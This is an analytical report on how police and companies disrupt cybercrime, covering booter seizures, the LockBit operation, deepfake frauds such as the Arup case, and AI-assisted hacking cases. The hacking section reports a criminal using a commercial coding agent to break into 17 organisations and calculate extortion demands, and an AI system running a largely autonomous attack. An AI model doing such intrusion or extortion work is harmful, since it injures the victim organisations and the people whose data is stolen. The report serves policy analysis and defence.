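Of the 48 booters seized in December 2022, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. Some operators already owned spare domains. Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, found that the operator of one booter seized in 2018 had registered its replacement domain six months earlier. Within three days the new site was among the million most popular websites, and customers' old passwords still worked.

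All 11 booters seized in May 2023 came back. Nine of them had also been seized in the first round, and these typically had a new site running within an hour of registering its address. The first round had removed the less committed operators, and those who remained had practice at rebuilding their sites.

Displacement happens when customers move to another seller. After the 2018 seizures, one surviving booter held about 60% of the market. There was less displacement in 2022–23, when the two largest booters kept roughly the same share and many small ones appeared. Attacks may also shift to other methods. From March 2019, the attack totals booters reported kept rising while the attacks recorded by the decoys levelled off. Collier and colleagues think booters were moving to hijacked computers, which the decoys could not detect.

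Some effects lasted longer. In the first wave, 23 booters never returned, and those that did had 80–90% fewer visitors. Some operators left the business, and one offered his source code for sale. Five years earlier, users on Hack Forums had mocked British police's ability, and many had thought booters were legal. By 2023 they expected arrests more often and seldom claimed that booters were legal. Attacks still recovered within six weeks, so the change in attitudes had not removed the demand.

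### LockBit

In 2024 police used many of the same methods against LockBit, a ransomware group. Its developers leased their software to other criminals, called affiliates, who broke into organisations and kept about 80% of each ransom. According to the UK government, the group carried out a quarter of the world's ransomware attacks in 2023. If a victim refused to pay, LockBit threatened to publish the stolen data on its "leak site".

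The LockBit investigation grew out of work by the regional cybercrime unit in south-west England. The National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group* (2024) describes how officers secretly got inside LockBit's network and then took it over with police from ten other countries. The security company Trend Micro saw LockBit's sites go down at about 8 p.m. on 19 February and return an hour later with a police notice. In three countries, police seized servers used to steal victims' data. They also seized 28 servers belonging to affiliates. Officers arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine, and authorities froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. Police also obtained over 1,000 keys that could unlock victims' files, and later more than 2,500.

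The agency then used LockBit's own leak site to publish what it had found. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) describes this as a central part of the plan, because affiliates had to trust LockBit with their money and identities. Police showed that LockBit had kept data that victims had paid to have deleted. LockBit had also claimed to have expelled an affiliate for attacking a children's hospital, but he stayed and built 127 more attacks.

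LockBit had a new leak site within days. In May 2024 Britain, the United States and Australia imposed sanctions on Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian they named as its leader. He had once offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him. The United States also offered a reward of up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest.

The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* (2024) reported that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73% and its active affiliates from 194 to 69. LockBit was padding its new site with old victims and other groups' attacks. These figures come from the agency that led the operation and cover less than three months. But *Inside LockBit* (2025) also cites an estimate by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, that the group's revenue fell by almost 80%.

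LockBit has partly recovered since. By late August 2026, RansomLook's tracking page *Lockbit5* had counted 336 victims posted by the group's latest version. IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026) reports that the group claimed 26 and 33 victims in two consecutive weeks of June but only four to ten a week from early August. The criminals write these lists themselves, so some entries may be false.

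Other groups have meanwhile grown. *Ransomware : un été 2026 d’une violence inédite* (Marchive, 2026) reports that July and August 2026 broke all previous records for ransomware activity, led by Qilin and The Gentlemen. The operation clearly hurt LockBit for a long time, but two and a half years later there was more ransomware overall. There might have been even more without the operation, but there is no comparison group to settle the question, as there was when Britain was compared with the United States for the search adverts.

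### Whether ransomware groups stop

Meurs and colleagues studied 29 interventions, including arrests, sanctions and server seizures, using data on 12,250 victims named on leak sites between February 2020 and March 2024. Of the 17 groups with an active leak site when authorities acted, seven stopped, eight continued and two changed their names. The groups that continued usually had fewer victims afterwards. Groups stopped most often after police took down their leak site, although nine of the 13 experts interviewed had expected such takedowns to be mainly symbolic.

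Ransomware groups often disappear without police action, so some of the seven closures out of 17 would probably have happened anyway. The study cites an estimate that the average strain lasted 70 days in 2022, though that benchmark is too low for the groups police targeted, which tended to be larger and longer-lived. The data also end two weeks after the LockBit operation, too soon to count the group's recovery.

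The researchers recommend frequent small interventions rather than one large one. The booter evidence gives this only limited support, since the second, smaller wave of takedowns had little effect. Varying the method, which Meurs and colleagues also recommend, may matter more than repeating it.

In *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, Smeets, MacColl and colleagues propose judging each operation by its severity, its scope, how long it lasts and the signal it sends. They warn against mistaking publicity for impact, which is useful advice for police because they announce takedowns on the day the effect is largest.

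### A small part of a larger network

Police could not have done most of this alone. Domain companies redirected the seized addresses, and Google removed booters from its search results after at least 25 requests from the National Crime Agency. Companies have also acted without police. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite.

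In *Policing Cybercrimes* (2007), the criminologist David Wall described the public police as a small part of a network that keeps order online, alongside users, website moderators, internet providers and companies' security staff. Many online crimes cause losses too small for police to investigate individually, but a bank or email provider can block thousands of attempts at once. Britain prosecuted only about 100 hackers in the first decade of its Computer Misuse Act. Wall concluded that police needed better relationships with the rest of the network as well as more skill and staff.

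Disruption may be the only action available when offenders are out of reach, but it does not give victims justice. Showing a police notice to a booter customer compensates no one, and a man who lost his savings may want more than the removal of the account used to take them. Murray Mackenzie, head of fraud prevention at the phone company Virgin Media O2, said that "only the justice system can take down the organised criminal gangs" behind fraud. Disruption can still help victims directly, as the LockBit keys did, though they came too late for those who had already paid or rebuilt their systems.

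Accountability is a harder problem, because a suspect in court can see the evidence and appeal, while somebody whose bank closes an account may never learn why. Wall worried mainly about self-appointed groups of internet users, which had no public mandate and sometimes broke the law. Companies are subject to regulators and can be sued, but they may still prefer to block a customer they are unsure about because they lose little if they are wrong. The risk is greatest for people criminals use to move money. The Children's Society has warned that young people forced into this work face prosecution and "financial blacklisting", even though they are victims.

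### The Online Crime Centre

The UK government's *New disruption unit launched in crackdown on fraud* (2026), published in March, announced an Online Crime Centre built around this kind of cooperation. The centre has over £30 million in funding and was due to start work in April. It brings together police, intelligence agencies, government, banks, mobile networks and technology companies. Lloyds Banking Group was the first organisation to help fund its development.

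The members are meant to pool what each knows about a fraud. A bank may know the account that received the money, a phone network the number that sent the text, and a social media company the profile that placed the advert. Report Fraud will supply victims' reports. In the van fraud described earlier, a match between these records might reveal the seller's other victims before anyone had linked their reports.

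The centre's staff will identify accounts, websites and phone numbers that gangs rely on and have them frozen, blocked or removed. The announcement mentions no new legal powers, so the centre will presumably depend on its members' existing powers and on companies' right to refuse customers. The announcement also does not explain how to challenge a mistaken block. The centre will later join up with the planned National Police Service.

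This suits fraud better than a one-off seizure, because the centre can keep blocking new accounts as they appear. It could still push fraud elsewhere, since criminals can switch to banks, phone networks or messaging services that share less data. At the launch, Ruth Evans, who chairs the industry body Stop Scams UK, appealed to companies "still on the sidelines".

The announcement set no targets. Companies involved already publish large numbers, such as the 139 million fraudulent texts that VodafoneThree blocked in 2025, but a rise in blocked texts could mean better filters or more fraud. A better test would compare losses reported by customers of member companies with losses reported by customers of other companies, before and after the centre began work. It would run for at least a year, because anyone who had studied the 2022 booter seizures for only six weeks would have concluded that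 they worked.

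## AI-assisted fraud: what police have recorded so far

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, inviting him to a group video call about confidential transactions. The finance chief and several colleagues he saw on the call were deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people's faces and voices. Fortune (2024) reported that he was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside. He then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million), and discovered the fraud about a week after it began, when he checked with head office.

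Police received a report on 29 January, after all 15 transfers had been made, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). Police thought the offenders had made the video in advance from clips and voice recordings of the executive that anyone could download, according to *LCQ9*, a Hong Kong government written answer to legislators in June 2024. Because the recording could not answer questions, the offenders ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message. The deepfake only had to convince the employee for long enough to make him trust those messages.

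Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025). Social engineering means manipulating people rather than computers, and nobody had broken into Arup's systems. Out of curiosity, Greig spent about 45 minutes trying to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software. The result wasn't very convincing, but he was surprised at how far he got.

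Deception was already a serious offence in Hong Kong, so police had a law to apply. They also had a trail, since Dezeen reported that the money had gone to five local bank accounts. But they were still investigating in June 2024, and no arrest or recovery of money appears to have been made public since. A local account may be a weak lead because its holder may be somebody the offenders paid. Hong Kong police run campaigns telling people not to rent, lend or sell their bank accounts.

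### Cases police found for themselves

Hong Kong police have kept separate figures on deepfake fraud since 2023. They recorded four cases up to November 2024.

| Date | What the offenders did | Money involved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Swapped faces to apply for online loans with stolen identities | HK$200,000 | Nine arrests |
| January 2024 | Showed Arup's employee a fake video call | About HK$200 million | Under investigation in June 2024 |
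| May 2024 | Played an altered video of a finance chief to an employee of a trading company | Nearly HK$4 million | Under investigation in June 2024 |
| October 2024 | Swapped faces on video calls to draw men into fake investments | HK$360 million | 27 arrests |

Police found the loan gang through their own intelligence work, and the Hong Kong government said the same of the October case. Four cases are too few to prove a pattern, and an investigation that begins with intelligence usually has a suspect from the start. Still, these cases plausibly went better because a gang that is still working has premises, staff and computers for police to find. By the time a victim reports a fake call, the callers have gone and the accounts may be empty.

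Police have had more success since. On 6 October 2026 they charged nine more people over a cross-border cryptocurrency fraud that used deepfakes, bringing the total to 14, including the alleged mastermind, according to The Standard's *Police charge nine more in 34m deepfake crypto scam*. All are charged with conspiracy to defraud, so prosecutors did not need an offence specific to AI.

### Two official counts

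In 2025, the FBI's complaint center, IC3, recorded for the first time whether complaints involved AI. It received 22,364 complaints that did, with losses of $893 million, or 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. The average loss was about $39,900, compared with $20,700 across all complaints.

The mix of crimes explains about two-thirds of the gap between these averages, so they do not show that AI doubles what a fraudster can take. Investment fraud, which causes large losses, accounts for almost a fifth of the AI complaints but only 7% of all complaints. If each type of crime in the AI complaints had its usual average loss, those complaints would have averaged about $33,600.

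In Britain, Report Fraud and its predecessor, Action Fraud, logged 193 reports in 2024–25 in which victims identified AI as a factor, and 956 in 2025–26. Losses in these cases rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. The 2025–26 losses averaged about £10,000 per report, close to the average for all reported fraud. Report Fraud (2026) put all reported losses in 2024–25 at £2.6 billion, so AI cases made up about 0.05% of losses that year.

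With totals this small, a single case can change the trend. Arup lost about £20 million, twice the British total for AI-assisted fraud in 2025–26. That total excludes the loss because it happened in Hong Kong in an earlier year.

AI features in about 0.3% of British reports, a seventh of the American share. The two systems may prompt victims differently or apply the AI label differently, as fraudsters probably don't use AI seven times as often against Americans. The FBI counts complaints that contain "AI-related information", which could be broader than the British test.

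The American figures also vary widely by type of crime.

| Crime type, 2025 | AI-related complaints | Share of all complaints of this type | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
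| Fake technical support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million | 4.8% |

Business email compromise, in which an offender poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, is the American category closest to the Arup fraud. Total losses from its 135 complaints were only slightly more than Arup lost in a week. The employment category includes fake applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews, apparently to get access to a company's network.

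### What victims notice

Both counts depend on victims noticing AI and mentioning it. In the American figures, phishing has the lowest share of AI complaints, although AI is especially useful for it. The National Assessment Centre (2026), part of Britain's National Crime Agency, thinks it highly likely that language models are contributing to significant growth in the volume and sophistication of phishing. A fake video of a celebrity is easier to identify afterwards than an AI-written email. One British victim invested after seeing such a video and later found warnings that AI had probably generated it.

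Age may also affect how often victims report AI. People aged 60 or over report it in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.4% of all other complaints. A slightly larger share of older people's complaints is about investment fraud, the type in which victims most often report AI, so one would expect them to report it more often. They may be less likely to recognise a deepfake, though the frauds that target them may also differ in other ways.

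The FBI notes that AI-related losses made up $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the figures would look the same if most investment fraudsters used no AI.

The counts can also be too high. Some British victims believe that criminals cloned their voices to get past telephone banking security, but an offender with a stolen password might not have needed a clone. The bank's recordings could help show what happened. A fake scheme that promised to trade shares using AI might also be counted as AI crime, even if the offender used no AI. In the FBI's breakdown, only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI complaints fall under a listed crime type, compared with about three-quarters of all complaints. It is unclear what the other 40% of the AI complaints were about.

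The fivefold rise in Britain has several possible causes. Reports of other kinds of fraud have also risen, and police do not attribute all of this to more crime. City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026) records a 31% rise in reports of investment fraud. Reports of romance fraud rose by 29%, which police attributed partly to greater awareness and confidence among victims, according to FStech's *Romance fraud victims lost over £102m last year* (2026).

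AI reports grew far faster than that, but awareness of AI may have grown faster than awareness of fraud. If the share of victims who noticed AI rose from 2% to 10%, the number of AI reports would rise fivefold without any increase in AI fraud. Report Fraud also replaced Action Fraud two-thirds of the way through 2025–26, which may have changed how victims described their cases.

Official counts in Hong Kong are also incomplete. The police count deepfake frauds, but the government told legislators in July 2026 that the police keep no figures on blackmail involving AI (*LCQ11*). It said the reason was that AI is a tool for committing blackmail, not a category of crime. That is correct in law, but IC3 has shown that police can record the tool as well as the offence.

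Police could get better evidence from the phones and computers they seize from gangs. These can show which software the members used and how often, whether or not any victim noticed. This evidence would still cover only the gangs that police catch, which may be less skilled than the rest.

### What AI makes easier for fraudsters

AI loosens the limits that language and staff time place on fraud. A chatbot can write fluent, official-sounding messages for somebody who barely speaks the victim's language. According to the FBI, investment fraudsters also use AI to quickly produce thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to the victim.

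The third is the need for a believable identity. Lo's *Hongkongers lose HK$200 million to scams in a week, AI voice-cloning used* reports that a merchant who wanted to buy cryptocurrency mining equipment sent HK$145 million to fraudsters who had imitated the voice of a mainland company's financial manager. In 2026 a businessman in Singapore lost over S$4.9 million after joining a fake government meeting about the Strait of Hormuz crisis that included deepfakes of political leaders (SUTD, *Scammers impersonate Prime Minister's Secretary using deepfake technology*, 2026). Scams that use cloned voices of relatives in trouble have attracted much attention, but Americans reported losing only about $5 million to such "distress" scams in 2025.

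The Singapore fraudsters asked their victim to sign a confidentiality agreement, and Arup's employee also thought he was dealing with confidential transactions. Fraudsters relied on secrecy long before AI, and they still need it with deepfakes because it discourages victims from phoning the real person, which would expose the fraud. Hong Kong police also advise people to ask a caller to turn their head from side to side. That would have exposed a recording like the one in the Arup case, but live face-swapping software may eventually pass the test, so phoning the real person is probably the better habit.

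### Moving the money

AI does much less to help offenders receive and keep the money. Victims still have to send it somewhere, and police and banks can sometimes intercept it. In March 2025, police in Singapore and Hong Kong traced and withheld over US$499,000 from a scam involving "digital impersonation", according to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025).

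Hong Kong's banks now warn customers who are about to pay an account that police have linked to fraud. The alerts work whether or not the fraud involves a deepfake, but only if someone has already reported the account. They covered only one payment system in January 2024, when Arup lost its money, but had expanded to most everyday transfers by the end of that year.

Despite these measures, Hong Kong police were falling behind on fraud overall. The Security Bureau's *Replies to initial written questions raised by Legislative Council Members* shows that reported losses almost doubled between 2022 and 2024, from HK$4.85 billion to HK$9.15 billion. The sum that police intercepted rose only from HK$1.36 billion to HK$1.48 billion, falling from 28% of losses to 16%. Arrests more than doubled, but the share of cases solved fell from 12.0% to 10.6%. Three deepfake cases in 2024 cannot explain these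 trends, though AI may have helped in other cases without anyone noticing.

The National Assessment Centre reports that criminals also use AI to create fake identities for bank and mobile phone applications. The Hong Kong loan gang did something similar, but over about ten months it obtained only a thousandth of what Arup lost.

Cryptocurrency is a more serious way around these controls, since there is often no receiving bank to call. It was involved in 74% of AI-related losses reported to IC3, compared with 54% of all losses, mostly because so many of the AI complaints concern investment fraud.

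### Scam compounds

Much of this investment fraud comes from scam compounds, guarded sites where criminal groups house large numbers of people who defraud strangers online. The FBI says organised groups based in Southeast Asia commit most cryptocurrency investment fraud, using trafficked people as forced labour. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to this type of fraud in 2025. One of the targets in *Deepfakes, voice cloning and weaponised AI* (Gil, 2026) is an Australian couple who were looking for a low-risk investment for their pension. The National Assessment Centre, citing Interpol, says compounds are now spreading beyond Southeast Asia.

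So far AI seems to help the workers in these operations more than it replaces them, since groups that use deepfake software apparently still have people on the calls. The gang that Hong Kong police raided in October 2024 worked from a 4,000-square-foot industrial unit. The Star's *Hong Kong fraudsters use deepfake tech to swindle love-struck men* (2024) reported that software gave its members the faces of attractive women on video calls, while the gang recruited university graduates to set up fake trading platforms. The Record reported that the United Nations drugs and crime office had found more than ten sellers on the messaging service Telegram offering deepfake software specifically to criminal groups in Southeast Asia.

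But this evidence does not show that AI has had little effect on the labour involved. A compound could keep the same number of workers and have each deceive several times as many people. Forced labour costs the groups little, so they may have less reason than a legitimate call centre to replace people with software. Most of the detailed evidence also dates from 2024, and chatbots have improved a great deal since.

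The workers are one of the few parts of these frauds that police can find. A building full of people needs a landlord, food and electricity, and some of those people may be willing to testify. A group that replaced most of its workers with software would be much harder to find. Raids rarely recover much of the money, though. At the headquarters of the Hong Kong gang, which had taken about $46 million, police seized about $25,750 in suspected proceeds and some luxury watches.

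### Whether AI changes fraud

Greig thinks the crime against Arup was essentially an old one, since people have always deceived others for gain and now have better technology for it. The National Assessment Centre similarly says criminals currently use generative AI to improve existing frauds rather than create new ones, though it expects their use of it to grow. Citing Europol's 2025 assessment of organised crime, it adds that groups with technical skills can sell their tools to criminals who lack those skills, which makes it easier to get into fraud.

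Police figures give reason for caution about the scale of AI-assisted fraud. Hong Kong police recorded 44,480 frauds in 2024 and received three deepfake cases in the first eleven months of that year. In June 2024, a legislator cited a study that had reportedly found a tenfold annual rise in deepfake scams there. Both figures could be right, because companies may block many attempts and never report them, but the study is a poor guide to how many people lost money. The police count of deepfake cases is also too narrow to measure AI fraud, since it leaves out scams in which a chatbot wrote the messages.

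The Arup case alone accounted for about 2% of all the money reported lost to fraud in Hong Kong that year. Deepfakes may therefore matter most in a few very large thefts, while chatbots make ordinary scams cheaper to run. The effect of chatbots would strain police more, because officers have to sort every report, and it is also harder to detect in official counts.

### The proposed AI Crime Taskforce

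In March 2025 researchers at Lancaster University and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, concluded that British police lacked the tools to deal with AI-enabled crime. They had consulted and interviewed people in government, industry and law enforcement in Britain and elsewhere in Europe over four months. They found that criminal use of AI was at an early stage but accelerating substantially.

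Like the American workshops of 1999, these interviews are better evidence of what police lacked than of how fast crime was growing. The later figures from Report Fraud only weakly support the finding on growth.

*AI and Serious Online Crime* (Burton, 2025) recommended an AI Crime Taskforce within the National Crime Agency. It would collect data from all British police on how criminal groups use AI, work with companies to make AI harder for criminals to exploit, and expand police use of AI against criminal networks. According to Lancaster University, the study also recommended a working group at Europol and the use of intelligence on criminals to guide the testing of AI models, so that they comply with fewer criminal requests. Such testing would help with models whose developers cooperate, but the researchers were also concerned about criminals exploiting new Chinese systems, whose developers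 may have little contact with British police.

The study proposes putting the taskforce in the National Cyber Crime Unit, which has technical staff but exists mainly to deal with hacking and malware. Much of the growth the study found was in fraud, where the City of London Police take the lead. A taskforce in the cyber unit would need regular access to Report Fraud's data, or it would miss most of the victims.

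In its report a year later, the National Assessment Centre largely agreed with the study about the direction in which the threat is changing. The report draws on an internal 2025 update about fraud using generative AI, so the agency was already tracking part of what the taskforce would record. In 2026 the government also announced Police.AI, which will test AI tools for police forces, and the Online Crime Centre, which pools data on fraud. Each would do part of the taskforce's job, but neither is responsible for recording how criminals use AI across every kind of crime.

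The Home Office plans to move the National Crime Agency into the new National Police Service, so a taskforce set up in the agency now would probably have to move within a few years. That is a reason to give the work to existing staff first, who could start recording AI use before it is clear where a permanent unit belongs.

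## AI-assisted hacking: cases found by companies and by police

Fraud victims and hacked organisations can report an offender's use of AI only if they notice it. In hacking cases, the company that supplies the AI sometimes notices first.

### The extortion case Anthropic reported

In August 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described a criminal who had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month and then demand money. The agent, an AI system that can write and run software, did much of the work inside the victims' networks as well as giving advice. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) lists government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions among the victims.

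The offender threatened to publish what the agent had taken, rather than locking the victims' files. The stolen data included patients' records, bank details and, from a defence contractor, export-controlled documents. The agent also studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. Demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin, with deadlines of two to three days. The Japan Times (2025) reported that Anthropic called such widespread criminal use of a commercial AI tool "unprecedented".

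The company banned the accounts, started work on software to detect similar activity, and shared technical details of the attacks with "key partners". In describing the case, it did not mention a referral to police, and no arrest appears to have been made public since. The partners may have included police, and an extortion investigation across several countries can take more than a year. Still, the only known sanction is a ban, and the offender can try another company's model.

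Anthropic could see that one person was behind all 17 attacks, and police could have made good use of that knowledge. The victims were in more than one country, so any complaints they made probably went to different forces, which had little reason to link them.

In September 2026 Anthropic described more operations that it had disrupted, including Russian-aligned espionage against more than 20 organisations and breaches by people affiliated with the hacking group ShinyHunters (Otto, 2026, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*). Arrests are unlikely in the espionage case, whatever Anthropic shares with police, because states seldom hand over people who spy for them.

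### The Japanese teenagers

Police in Tokyo have arrested several people, not always because a victim complained. In February 2025 they arrested three boys aged 14, 15 and 16 over fraudulent contracts with the phone company Rakuten Mobile. The boys had allegedly bought more than 3.3 billion IDs and passwords from somebody they met on Telegram, and used a program to sign up for phone lines in other people's names. They sold at least 2,500 of the contracts for cryptocurrency worth about $50,000, according to VnExpress' *Japanese teens arrested for using ChatGPT to create illegal phone contracts* (2025).

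Press reports agree that the boys made the program with generative AI but do not say how much of it the AI wrote. *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (2025), an editorial published in The Star, adds that they also used ChatGPT to work more efficiently.

The fraud had run since November 2023. In a letter of guidance, *通信の秘密の保護、漏えい報告書の提出及びコンプライアンス・リスク管理体制構築の徹底について（指導）* (2025), Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications found that the group had obtained login details for at least 7,002 lines, which also gave access to customers' call records. Rakuten Mobile knew this by 27 February 2025 but did not tell the ministry until 17 June, although the law requires a report without delay. The delay did not prevent the arrests, because the company was cooperating with police throughout, but it shows that a victim can help detectives and still leave regulators and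 customers uninformed.

In the second, larger case, somebody took about 7.25 million membership records from the operator of Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafes, in January 2025. The offender had announced the attack beforehand and reported its success live on social media. Police came across a suspect the next month while investigating a different group of minors. They arrested him in November for allegedly buying Pokémon cards with someone else's credit card, and again in December over the attack. Police said he was 17 and had written his program with ChatGPT. He admitted the charges and told investigators that finding weaknesses in systems was fun, according to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025).

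In July 2026 police arrested an 18-year-old over the same attack, again having first arrested him for an unrelated fraud. He denied parts of the allegations. Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026) reported that the first boy's case was still before a juvenile court, a year and a half after the attack. Existing laws on unauthorised access, computer fraud and obstructing a business covered the conduct in both Japanese cases, so prosecutors needed no new offence.

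A third Japanese case shows how a prompt complaint can help police, whether or not a suspect used AI. The anime streaming service Bandai Channel reported an attack in November 2025 that had forced it to suspend service. Detectives identified a 15-year-old boy from communication records and arrested him in June 2026 for allegedly accessing another person's account. Further investigation linked him to the wider attack, and police had arrested him over that too by early July, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* (2026). According to The Record, he had carried on after the company blocked him, which gave police more activity to trace.

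### Sixty companies in forty days

The most important police case of 2026 came from South Korea. In June a company reported a hacker to police in Seoul. Between July and September officers arrested five accomplices, and in early October they arrested a man in his twenties who had given instructions over Telegram. They then used records of the hacking to identify the alleged ringleader, aged 32, and arrested him on 15 October. Police said the seven suspects had stolen 8.2 million records from about 90 organisations, including hospitals, golf courses and private schools (박, 2026, *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미*).

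Police took four months to get from complaint to arrest, which is quick for a hacking case, but two-thirds of the victims were attacked while police were already working on the case and arresting the ringleader's associates. He began using AI heavily in late August, two months after the investigation opened, and then broke into 60 organisations in about 40 days. The group had broken into about 30 in the previous year. His rate was roughly 18 times as high, though part of the increase came from attacking almost anyone instead of choosing targets.

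AI did much less to increase the group's income. The group demanded a total of 360 million won ($272,000) from 38 organisations, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). Only one organisation paid anything, and the amount was 300,000 won (about $230).

Only 15 of the roughly 90 victims had reported the theft. Police initially based the case on about 900,000 records taken from those 15, or 11% of the total. Some of the others may not have known about the intrusion until police found it, and some may have chosen not to report it. Unreported thefts do more harm when an offender can attack more organisations, because police miss chances to stop him before the next attack.

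### How much skill offenders still need

Seoul police concluded that large-scale hacking no longer requires a professional group and that AI is lowering the barrier to cybercrime. Their suspect only partly fits this conclusion, because although he had not studied computing, he had spent three years at a security company testing clients' systems by attacking them.

The Kaikatsu Club suspects were not beginners either. The first had been programming since elementary school and had won an award in a cybersecurity competition, and the second had come third in one. A better example of an unskilled offender is a man from Kawasaki whom Tokyo police arrested in May 2024. His was Japan's first arrest for making malware with generative AI. He had never worked in IT and told police he wanted to earn easy money from ransomware. In October 2024 a court gave him a suspended three-year sentence, according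 to Trend Micro's *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察* (2024). He was convicted of creating the software, which is an offence in Japan even if nobody uses it.

The cases so far give better evidence that AI greatly speeds up moderately skilled people than that it turns novices into successful hackers. Arrests may give a distorted picture, since police catch careless people more often, including those who boast on social media.

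In 2024, people aged 14 to 19 already made up 27.8% of suspects (72 people) in Japanese unauthorised-access cases, according to national police figures in Miyagi Prefectural Police's *STOP⚠不正アクセスは他人事じゃない* (2025). Teenagers don't need AI if a friend has already written the program. The Rakuten Mobile boys passed their program to another teenager, who used it in a further crime. Members of a group chat shared the Kaikatsu Club program, and police believe a boy then in the sixth grade may have taken part in that attack.

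Models have become much more capable since those attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was so good at hacking, and offered it to selected organisations to help them secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research organisation, judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Such safeguards restrict only the models they are built into. In November Google's researchers confirmed that an AI system had built and run an attack that stole thousands of logins in under six hours with hardly any human involvement, according to IBTimes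 UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026).

### What the logs can prove

Detectives investigating the Love Bug had a telephone line and a rejected thesis proposal, but nothing that showed what their suspect had meant to do. A commercial AI service may keep the user's instructions, the model's replies, the time of each exchange, and the network addresses and payment details linked to the account. In an extortion case, those records could include a list of victims and a draft of each ransom note.

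Prosecutors in Sydney allege that a 40-year-old man used ChatGPT to write software that downloaded almost 9,000 restricted documents from a courts website. He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors want to use his conversations with the chatbot as evidence, in what is believed to be one of the first Australian cases of its kind. His lawyer said he had asked ChatGPT whether what was done was unauthorised, and suggested that prosecutors must prove he knew it was (see Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026)). That question could help either side, since it might show that he suspected he was breaking the law or that he honestly didn't know.

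The lawyer also estimated that the proposed exhibits came to at least 10,000 pages. At a minute a page, one person would need almost five working weeks to read them. AI may help with this reading too. Seoul police built their own AI system on an internal network to analyse evidence in the South Korean case.

If an offender downloads a model and runs it on his own computer, no company can see the conversations, ban him or hand over records under a warrant. Police then have to rely on the victim's records, tracing the money, and whatever is left on the computer if they find it. They can still seize servers that an offender has rented. Police were in roughly the same position before commercial AI services existed, except that the offender may now work much faster.

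### What AI companies must tell police

No general rule in the United States, Britain or the European Union requires an AI company to tell police that a customer is hacking somebody.

| | What the company must report | What it may disclose unprompted | How police obtain chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Child sexual abuse material it becomes aware of | Chats, where somebody risks death or serious injury, or to protect its own service | Warrant |
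| Britain | A few matters, such as certain information about terrorism | Personal data needed to prevent or detect crime | Judge's order, or a direct demand to an American company |
| European Union | Suspected crimes that threaten life or safety, if it counts as a hosting service | Signs of a possible crime, with the data needed to explain them | National order, or possibly a European Production Order |

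Since August 2025, the EU has also required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Stealing a hospital's records might fall outside it, and the AI Office is a regulator that employs no detectives. A Californian law passed in 2025 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, but it targets catastrophes, so a campaign like the one against the 17 organisations would probably not count.

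Companies can choose to report more. *Man Indicted in Israel After Claude Flags Alleged Threats* (Waqas, December 2026) describes a man facing charges after Claude flagged alleged threats to kill his wife. Police say he had asked the chatbot to delete the whole conversation. Threats to life are the easiest case for disclosure, because the law in most places plainly allows it and the company can see who is at risk. Theft of data from strangers' networks rarely meets both conditions.

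When American police want records from an AI company, they usually begin by asking it to preserve the account for 90 days, which they can extend by another 90. They can then use a subpoena to get the customer's name, payment details and network addresses, and a judge's warrant to get the chats. The 1986 law behind this procedure was written for email and data storage, and it is debatable whether it covers chatbots, but large AI companies generally ask for a warrant anyway.

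British police can send a demand straight to an American company under the 2022 agreement if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least three years. Blackmail qualifies, but the basic offence of unauthorised access has a maximum of two years, so police need evidence of something more serious, such as intent to commit fraud or damage a system.

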